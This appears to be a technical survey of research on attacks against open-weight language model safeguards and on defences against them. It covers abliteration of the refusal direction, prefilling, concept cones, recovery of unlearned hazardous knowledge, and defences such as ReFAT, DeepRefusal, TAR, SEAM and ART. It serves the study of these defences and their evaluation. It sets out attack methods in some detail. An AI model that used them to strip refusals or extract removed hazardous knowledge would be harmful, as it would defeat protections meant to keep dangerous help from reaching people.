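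Models keep most of their abilities after the refusal direction is removed, but their scores fall somewhat on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 52.8% to 48.7% for Llama-3-8B.

### Training the model to refuse anyway

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They found that successful prompts from four kinds of text attack, including GCG and PAIR, moved the model's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. Deleting the direction during training could therefore simulate many text attacks at once.

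Training keeps changing the model's activations, so ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then deletes the direction for about half of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, H(x) - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big]$$

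Here $H(x)$ is the model's activations on request $x$, $R$ is the refusal component at each layer, and $y$ is the desired answer, which is a refusal if the request is harmful. Training deleted the direction with probability $p = 0.5$. The last term trains the model to keep helping with harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous.

The method takes little compute because it doesn't search for the worst change. Each training step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Embedding-space adversarial training and latent adversarial training each take 11 forward and 11 backward passes per step. R2D2, which trains against GCG, takes 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes.

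Yu and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from models trained in each of these ways. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, averaged over three judges.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | not tested |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
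| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

Without any attack, the Llama model trained with ReFAT gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests, and removing the refusal direction raised that rate by less than three percentage points. The increase was about 15 points on Mistral and 14 on Gemma. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one point on all three models.

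ReFAT also helped against text attacks, though it wasn't always the best defence. On Llama, it cut PAIR's success rate from 29.9% to 11.5%, the lowest rate of any method compared. GCG succeeded 13.3% of the time after ReFAT, compared with 9.1% after latent adversarial training.

When the refusal direction was missing, the trained Llama model often began its answer in a friendly, compliant tone, then declined or explained why the request was harmful. It had evidently learned to recognise harmful requests from other information in its activations.

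### How strong was the attack?

Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. To check this, they added the refusal vector and 99 random vectors of the same length to the residual stream, one at a time, and ranked them by how much each pushed the model towards a harmful answer over a refusal. Refusal vectors from the last few layers ranked near the top.

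Random vectors are a weak baseline because the residual stream has so many dimensions. Llama-3-8B's has 4,096, so the cosine similarity between a random vector and any particular direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The best of 99 random vectors would usually reach about 0.04. If a vector's effect is proportional to its similarity to the worst possible direction, a vector with a similarity of 0.1 would have a larger effect than practically all the random ones while doing only a tenth of the possible damage. A better comparison would use gradients to search for the worst direction, as latent adversarial training does.

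The main results have a similar weakness, because the only activation attack tested was the one ReFAT trains against. Yu and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the refusal direction on the trained models before attacking them. They also didn't test prefilling, embedding-space attacks or optimised changes to the activations.

Some attacks still worked against the trained Llama model. GCG sometimes found strings that made the model answer in Italian or very colloquial English, and it was less careful when it did. The paper suggests this happened because the refusal direction was computed from requests in standard English.

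The ReFAT tests may also have used a fairly mild version of the attack. It removed a different direction at each layer, then set the component along that direction to its average value for harmless requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selected the single most effective direction and removed it everywhere. This attack succeeded on 92.5% of requests with the undefended Llama-3-8B, compared with 53.3% in the ReFAT tests. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the attack method may explain only part of the gap.

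### Refusal uses more than one direction

A difference of averages finds one direction, but a model may have several that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them with gradient descent, adjusting the direction while keeping the model's weights frozen. Their loss rewarded a direction if removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

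They then looked for whole regions of such directions, called concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$, leaving out zero. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time. The attack became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially on smaller models.

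Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction also reduced how much of a perpendicular direction the model's activations contained, so they searched again for directions that could be removed without affecting each other. Most of these were less effective individually than the difference of averages. But in Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the usual refusal direction. Removing several differences of averages, taken from different layers, did not improve results in this way.

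The direction that averaging gives also depends on the choice of requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of requests that a model might decline. Some groups contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that were incomplete or asked for things the model couldn't do. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

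Removing a direction computed from one group often had little effect on the other groups. On Llama-3-8B, removing the most effective single-group direction made the model stop refusing 39.1% of the requests it had refused before. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 groups raised this to 69.5%. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 14.1% and 81.1%.

The mixed direction worked so well because the different kinds of refusal have a lot in common. Ten of the 11 directions, each added on its own, made all three models refuse at least 85% of requests, harmful and harmless alike, and which one was added mainly affected the wording of the refusals. The eleventh, for incomplete requests, worked on Gemma but had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core plus features specific to each kind. One direction can therefore be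 enough to break an ordinary model even though it doesn't capture everything about refusal.

Models also seem to detect harm separately from deciding to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and one for refusal in the tokens that follow. A model can still represent a request as harmful when an attack suppresses its refusal. This may be why ReFAT works, since a model that loses the usual refusal signal could learn to refuse using the harm signal instead.

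### What this means for a defence trained on one direction

In a simplified example with two directions, suppose harmless requests sit at (0, 0) and the model refuses whenever either coordinate is above 1. Harmful requests come in three equally common kinds, at (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), so the refusal direction the attacker computes points equally along both axes.

| Harmful request | After removing the average direction | After removing both directions |
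|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (2, −2), refuses | (0, 0), answers |
| (2, 2) | (0, 0), answers | (0, 0), answers |
| (0, 4) | (−2, 2), refuses | (0, 0), answers |

This model would appear to resist most of the attack in a test that removes only the average direction, but an attacker who removes both directions defeats it completely. A model that has learned to refuse without its original refusal direction may similarly have moved the decision to other directions, which an attacker with the weights can also look for.

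This attack could fail if the model spread its refusals over so many directions that removing them all also ruined its answers. Testing this would mean searching the defended model for refusal directions, with a method like the one used to find concept cones, and removing all the directions found at once. Wollschläger and colleagues studied only ordinary chat models, and neither they nor the developers of the later defences below report such a test on a ReFAT model.

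### DeepRefusal

DeepRefusal, a defence by Xie and colleagues, computes one refusal direction from the original model and keeps it fixed throughout training. During each training pass, it deletes that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Some examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so the method includes a form of recovery training.

Each trained model was attacked twice, once with the original model's refusal direction and once with a direction recomputed on the trained model. The table gives the attack success rates for versions of Llama-3-8B.

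| Training | Original model's direction | Recomputed direction |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Recovery training | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The circuit-breaker result shows that testing only recomputed directions can make a model look safer than it is. The recomputed direction hardly ever worked, but the original model's direction succeeded on almost half of the requests. Training had apparently made the difference of averages a poor guide to what controls refusal, without removing the weakness. An attacker can try both directions, so the higher success rate is the one that matters.

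On Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, DeepRefusal held up well against attacks using either the original or the recomputed refusal direction. On Llama-2-7B, attacks using the original direction never succeeded, but those using the recomputed one succeeded 36.9% of the time. Xie and colleagues give no result for a recomputed direction on Mistral-7B. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, still succeeded 73.5% of the time on that model.

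The results depend heavily on how often training deletes the refusal direction. The method uses the same probability to choose layers and then to choose tokens within them. At a probability of 0.3, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 11.1% of requests using the original direction and 73.5% using a recomputed one. At 0.5, the chosen setting, attacks using the recomputed direction succeeded on 3.3% of requests in this experiment and 0.2% in the main one. Raising the probability to 1 reduced the attack's success to zero, but the model then refused 49.5% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 28.5% at 0.5.

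Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the directions during training, as ReFAT does. Attacks using a recomputed direction succeeded on 75.8% of requests against this version, and on 77.4% against another that used a separate direction for each layer. They found that directions computed during training were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so deleting them taught the model little. These versions differ from ReFAT in their data and other details, so the results don't show that ReFAT would fail as badly, but they are a good reason to retest it with the stronger attack.

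In another experiment, Xie and colleagues removed the harmful openings from DeepRefusal's training data. The model still resisted removal of the refusal direction every time, but prefilling succeeded on 83.7% of requests, compared with 0.4% when the openings were included. Training against one white-box attack evidently gives little protection against another, and ReFAT's training data contained no harmful openings. Xie and colleagues tested prefilling and direction removal separately, but an attacker could use both at once.

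The DeepRefusal paper also tests several other ways of constructing directions on Llama-3-8B, including two based on concept cones. These attacks succeeded on at most 1.3% of requests with DeepRefusal, compared with 46.8% to 90.6% with the undefended model. This is encouraging, but it is unclear from the paper whether the directions were fitted to the defended model, as an adaptive attack would require, or reused from the original.

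### Does training against other changes help?

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand many different changes to its activations, concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B. They took the differences between activations for pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The two most important directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original chat model.

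Abbas and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction for each of three models, removed it, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. The original model refused 20.4% and the latent adversarially trained model refused 16.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model with embedding-space adversarial training refused 38.1%. The direction from the latent adversarially trained model was the most effective one to remove from all three models. They did not optimise any directions, so a stronger attack might have lowered all three refusal rates.

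### Varying how refusals begin

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) investigated why refusal ends up so concentrated. Example refusals tend to start with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", so each example trains the model to make the same first token more likely and pushes its activations in a similar direction. More varied openings should spread the changes over more directions.

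Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank of a matrix $M$ whose rows are the activation changes for different requests:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, divided by the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. It is 1 if all the changes lie along one line, and higher if they are spread out. For the matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, it equals one divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common token. Sixteen equally common first tokens give a stable rank of 16, but if one token starts half of the refusals, the stable rank is only 2.

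To test the idea, Labunets trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open-weight model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Different versions learned refusals with between one and 16 different first words. Labunets compared the versions at the earliest point in training when each refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions trained on more varied first words had a higher stable rank in their activations, and removing the refusal direction reduced their refusals by less. Over all of training, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the version with eight first words and 37.5 in the version with 16.

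Labunets recomputed the refusal direction on each version of the model using the same questions as the attack, which favours the attacker. But the attack removed only one direction, and varied openings should help most against that kind of attack. Labunets left the removal of several directions for later work and doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence by themselves. Developers could add them to a method such as DeepRefusal with very little extra work, although the evidence so far comes from one small model and a few dozen questions.

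## Do safeguards built to resist fine-tuning resist simpler attacks?

DeepRefusal and similar defences prepare a model for one particular edit to its activations. Other developers have focused on defending against fine-tuning, which looks like the harder threat because it can change every weight in the model. In tests so far, defences that survive fine-tuning have mostly failed against weaker attacks. Two well-known defences, TAR and SEAM, work by interfering with the attacker's training, but abliteration and prefilling involve no training.

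### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), one of the two defences that Qi and colleagues later re-tested. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step, the developer puts a copy of the model through a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps and measures how unsafe the copy has become, using a loss $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$. The developer then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ so that the attacked copy would have been safer:

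$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The second term preserves the model's predictions and activations on harmless text. Computing exactly how each original weight affects the copy 64 steps later may not be feasible, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift and applies the copy's gradient directly to the original weights.

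The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to keep the attacker's loss high, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions over many tokens worked better, and eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulation. They used this loss to restrict weapons knowledge. The version of TAR that protects refusals instead uses a loss that rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

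The knowledge version did well in the TAR paper's own tests. On WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while a model with RMU, an earlier unlearning method, rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. The refusal version did much less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, it gave harmful answers to 63.9% of HarmBench requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

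Tamirisa and colleagues considered only attackers who fine-tune, typically for about 500 steps, and explicitly left out attacks through the input. They never claimed that TAR would stop prefilling.

### SEAM

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which allows harmful fine-tuning to proceed but makes it ruin the model. SEAM trains the model to minimize the cosine similarity between the gradient of its loss on harmful answers and the gradient of its loss on harmless ones, so that the two gradients point in opposing directions.

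An attacker who takes a training step of size $\eta$ towards harmful answers changes the loss on harmless text, $\mathcal{L}_b$, roughly as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

If the gradients oppose each other, $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative, so each step towards harmful answers raises the loss on harmless text and makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM's training has two further terms. One makes harmful answers less likely, so that the attacker needs more steps, and the other keeps refusals likely.

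On Llama-2-7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four tests of general ability only from 51.6% to 50.8%. Weak fine-tuning attacks left the model mostly harmless, and the strongest pushed its average ability score below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues counted the defence as broken if the harmfulness score exceeded 10% while the ability score stayed above 30%. None of the attacks in their main set met both conditions. In a separate test on kinds of harm that SEAM's training had left out, the weakest attack met both, with a harmfulness score just over the threshold at 11.7% and an ability score of 49.7%.

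Defences of this type often fail against fine-tuning too if the attacker keeps training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on four open-weight models by continuing the same harmful training for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. Some runs also reduced the model's general ability.

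### Attacking without training

SEAM's trap works only if the attacker moves the weights along $g_a$. Prefilling doesn't change the weights. Abliteration changes them by removing a direction found by averaging activations, but nothing in SEAM's training makes that edit harm the model. TAR has a similar gap, since it prepares the model for weights that an attacker could reach by gradient descent, and the abliterated weights may be far from those.

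Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against these two attacks. They trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the same public conversation dataset as the refusal version of TAR. They then sent the models requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench, and had the HarmBench judge label the answers.

Their abliteration attack edits one layer at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the attacker tries three edit strengths on each, which gives 96 edited models. The attack counts as successful on a request if any of the 96 gives a harmful answer. The prefill was a single generic phrase of agreement. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, where "ordinary" means the model as Meta released it.

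| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 or 68 | 43 |
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
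| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 or 77 | 38 |

SEAM made the model safer when nobody attacked it, but gave almost no protection against abliteration on AdvBench and HarmBench. TAR resisted the attack better, but it is hard to know by how much because the paper gives two different figures for the same attack. In another comparison, which used a different judging model and held-out BeaverTails requests, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time.

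Prefilling did little, but this is weak evidence for the defences because the same phrase also did little to the ordinary model, and more carefully chosen prefills have worked far better on other models. SEAM was much more vulnerable on a small Qwen model, where the phrase raised the success rate from 1% to 34%.

Prefilling exploits safety that depends on the first few tokens, and it was the less successful of the two attacks. If shallow alignment means that kind of safety, the results don't quite support the conclusion in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a workshop version of the study, that these defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment".

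### What 96 attempts can hide

A single randomly chosen edit succeeded against SEAM on 4% of AdvBench requests. Trying twenty edits raised this to 49%, and trying all 96 raised it to 96%. So on average, about four of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer to a given request.

These averages don't show whether the same few edits worked for every request. If so, an attacker could find a good edit, save the edited model and use it for everything. Otherwise, the attacker has to search for a working edit for each request and pick out the useful answer. The more common form of abliteration edits every layer at once and might need fewer attempts.

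The judge's false alarms could also add up over so many attempts, though results for a smaller model suggest they were rare. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama with TAR, 48 attempts per request succeeded on only 9% of AdvBench requests, which implies a false alarm rate of at most about 0.2% per attempt. But an edit that garbles a model's answers might cause more false alarms.

TAR's poor result on HarmBench may be due more to repeated attempts than to abliteration. The full search succeeded on 77% of requests, but one random edit succeeded on 30%, and the unedited model already gave harmful answers to 29%.

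### Why TAR did better, and what it costs

Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly because it trains against a simulated attacker, whereas SEAM mostly lowers the probability of harmful answers. They also compared the abliterated models' activations after each model had written 128 tokens. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart in the TAR model, harder in the SEAM model and hardest in the ordinary one. This order matches the attack results, but a match across three models is weak evidence about the cause.

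Another possible reason is that TAR makes the model less capable. Kuo and colleagues found that a model scored 47.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with TAR and 68.0% without it. Tamirisa and colleagues had found smaller but still substantial losses, averaging 10.6 points across their three knowledge-restricted models. Their refusal version scored 6.3 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, down from 8.1. A less capable model will probably give fewer harmful answers that a judge accepts, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from lost ability.

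TAR's protection also seems to weaken in larger models. With 20 edits per request, abliteration succeeded on AdvBench 4% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 7% at 3 billion and 52% at 8 billion. Success rates varied between model families too. On a small Gemma model, abliteration succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests with TAR and 80% with SEAM.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues proposed a defence of their own, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which developers can use alone or add to TAR or SEAM. The training first tries abliterating each layer of the current model and finds the one where the edit makes harmful answers most likely. Writing $\tilde\theta$ for the weights after that edit, $y^-$ for a harmful answer and CE for the usual loss on predicting text, it then minimises

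$$\mathcal{L}_{ar} = -\log\big(\text{CE}(f_{\tilde\theta}(y^-),\, y^-)\big)$$

This makes the edited model worse at producing harmful answers. The developer applies the resulting gradient to the original weights, much as in TAR, and a second term trains the unedited model to keep giving safe answers. Unlike ART, ReFAT and DeepRefusal explicitly train the model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing.

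After 200 steps of ART on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, success rates on BeaverTails changed as follows:

| Starting model | Abliteration, before ART | Abliteration, after ART | With prefill, before ART | With prefill, after ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the improvement as 10% to 20%, though the reductions in their table range from 8 to 44 percentage points. Against abliteration alone, ART worked best on the ordinary model, so combining it with a defence against fine-tuning gave no extra benefit. In every case, an attacker would still succeed on about half of the requests or more. Kuo and colleagues deliberately kept the training light, and more of it might help.

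### Safety built in from the start

TAR, SEAM and ART all modify a finished model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, included SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers tried to make it safe earlier, during pretraining. They used safety pretraining, which means curating and adding to the pretraining data with safety in mind. The other two models were Qwen3.5-9B and a Llama-3.2-1B with a self-destructive safeguard.

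The researchers used two attacks on the models. One combined prefilling with a malicious system prompt (instructions that the software places before the conversation), and the other removed the refusal direction from the activations. Harmful answers increased substantially, and the paper concludes that safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning remain brittle against these simpler attacks. Because the three models differ in size and family, the comparison is better evidence that the problem is widespread than of which safeguard is best.

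These results make sense if the models still contain the harmful knowledge, because making knowledge hard to relearn doesn't stop an attacker from extracting what is already there. The knowledge version of TAR also tries to remove the knowledge, but Kuo and colleagues didn't test that version.

### Making the stolen answers unreliable

A newer defence assumes that attackers will remove the refusals. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to give fluent but wrong answers to harmful requests after abliteration. Training simulates abliteration and rewards the edited model for answers with a critical mistake, such as a wrong quantity or temperature. Other terms in the training objective keep the unedited model behaving as it did before.

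An experiment with a harmless marker phrase showed that training can tie a behaviour to the attack in this way. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write the phrase under simulated abliteration. On new prompts, the model wrote it 0.55% of the time before real abliteration and 99.98% afterwards.

The full defence met its targets on seven of eight models. After abliteration, between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to new harmful requests contained a mistake that a judging model rated as fatal to the procedure. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under the same attack. The attacker can't easily tell which answers are wrong, and testing them is expensive in chemistry or biology.

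Comparing many answers helps the attacker somewhat. On Qwen3-14B, taking the most common version of each element across 64 answers recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests. An attacker who could check whether each element was correct would have recovered one for 41.7%, and some other models leaked considerably more. Mistakes in a procedure can also make it dangerous.

This defence also works only if the attacker edits the weights. Russinovich deliberately left the unedited model's behaviour unchanged, so the defence does nothing against prompts that get past the model's refusals. Prefilling probably avoids it too, since it also leaves the weights unedited, and the unedited model was not trained to give wrong answers when its refusals fail.

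## Can unlearned hazardous knowledge be recovered without retraining?

Unlike refusal training, unlearning aims to remove the harmful knowledge itself, so that an attacker who gets past every refusal finds nothing useful. In published tests, attackers have recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge without retraining. The methods that best resisted recovery also did the most damage to the model's other abilities.

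### What counts as unlearned

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning as a safeguard that should still work after a jailbreak, because the model would lack the knowledge to help. The strictest standard requires the unlearned model to behave exactly like one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. Retraining a large model costs too much, so developers adjust the finished model to try to approximate that behavior.

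Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, use a standard better suited to open-weight models. They consider unlearning a failure if anyone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data nearly unrelated to the removed knowledge.

### How the main methods work

Developers start with a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and usually a retain set of material to keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set:

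$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss can grow without limit, so maximising it eventually wrecks the rest of the model too. Gradient difference counters this by minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$. *TOFU* (2024) reports that methods with a retain set did better than those without.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes gradient ascent more stable. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss is

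$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

Its gradient is the same as that of gradient ascent, but multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely, so training slows by itself. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Łucki and colleagues used, the factor is still about 0.67 when the answer has become a million times less likely. They also needed a retain term, because their models broke down quickly without one.

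RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes activations instead of answers. It trains a few early layers to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards the random vector, and the second keeps other activations as they were. Once an RMU model meets a hazardous term, its activations stay distorted for the rest of the prompt, and it tends to write gibberish.

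### How researchers measure forgetting

Most researchers measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark that Li and colleagues introduced. The version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers asked about related knowledge, such as precursors and components of the most hazardous material. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably can't help much with a weapon, but that a high score doesn't prove a model can.

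Łucki and colleagues take the model's answer to be whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability, so a model that would refuse still gets a score. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. If a model answers a share $k$ of the questions from stored knowledge and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. An accuracy of 64.4% then means it answers about 53% of the questions from stored knowledge, and 29.9% means about 7%.

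TOFU, the other common benchmark, contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model about all of them and then make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a comparison model that has never seen the forgotten ones. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts forgetting as meaningful when a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models' outputs.

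### The model that forgot Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues ran their embedding-space attack on a version of Llama-2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and checked the model's replies for keywords. The ordinary Llama 2 got 19 questions right (34.5%), and the unlearned model got two (3.6%).

The target openings did not contain the answers. Schwinn and colleagues also read the model's intermediate layers. At each step, they converted the residual stream after every layer into a token, which the model normally does only after the last layer. They then continued the text with the last layer's token. This gave them one candidate answer per layer.

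The table gives the percentage of questions for which a correct answer appeared at least once.

| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each question, last layer only | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Fitted to each question, several layers | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| One attack for all questions, last layer only | 25.5 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
| One attack for all questions, several layers | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

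Reading more layers always helped, although the last layer gave the most correct answers and the first 16 gave none. Adding more vectors never helped and usually hurt. Schwinn and colleagues think this is because the attack fitted the target openings too closely, which would also explain why a single attack for all questions worked better than a separate attack for each.

Sampling 100 answers to each question, with more randomness than usual, also produced a correct one for 27.8% of questions without any optimisation. Combining sampling with the embedding-space attack raised this to 38.2%, which is more than the ordinary model scored. Someone who tested the unlearned model only once per question would have concluded that almost none of the knowledge remained.

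However, the ordinary model had only one try per question, while the attacks had many. The comparison also lacks a model that was never trained on the books, which matters because a few of 100 random answers may be correct by chance. The gap between 30.9% and 34.5% is only two of the 55 questions.

Chen and colleagues later recovered all the forgotten information from the same unlearned model just by asking it questions in the usual chat format and rewording them by hand.

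Schwinn and colleagues used gradient ascent or gradient difference to make Llama 2 forget 1% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. Without an attack, answers scored 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after gradient difference. Embedding-space attacks raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54. When the attack vectors were fitted to only a quarter of the questions, answers to the rest scored up to 0.52, so the vectors can't have worked just by storing the answers.

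### Removing what unlearning added

Łucki and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge directly in three versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B: one unlearned with RMU, one unlearned with NPO, and one trained to prefer refusals to correct answers on hazardous topics. Comparing the first two with the third shows whether unlearning protects more than refusal training does.

The researchers used three attacks that leave the weights unchanged. The first reads an answer from each intermediate layer. The second, an improved version of GCG, searches for text to put before every question. The third removes directions from the activations, much like abliteration. To find these directions, the researchers ran the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous questions and took the difference between their average activations at each layer. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, in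 percent.

| Attack | Original model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading intermediate layers (best layer) | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimised text before the question | not tested | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing directions | not tested | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Removing directions undid RMU completely, while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 57%. The same attack raised the RMU model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 27.7% to 41.6%, close to the original model's 42.6%. RMU gave less protection against this attack than ordinary refusal training did.

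RMU evidently left the information needed to answer in the residual stream and mostly added a large vector on top of it. If training had fully achieved RMU's objective, every activation on hazardous text would equal the same vector $c\,u$ and would carry no information about the question. But accuracy still reached 56.7% when Łucki and colleagues removed the direction only at layer 7, the last layer that RMU had altered.

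RMU was most resistant, however, when Łucki and colleagues only read the intermediate layers. Reading activations can reveal only what the model has already retrieved. RMU disrupts the early layers, which probably stops the later ones from retrieving the answer.

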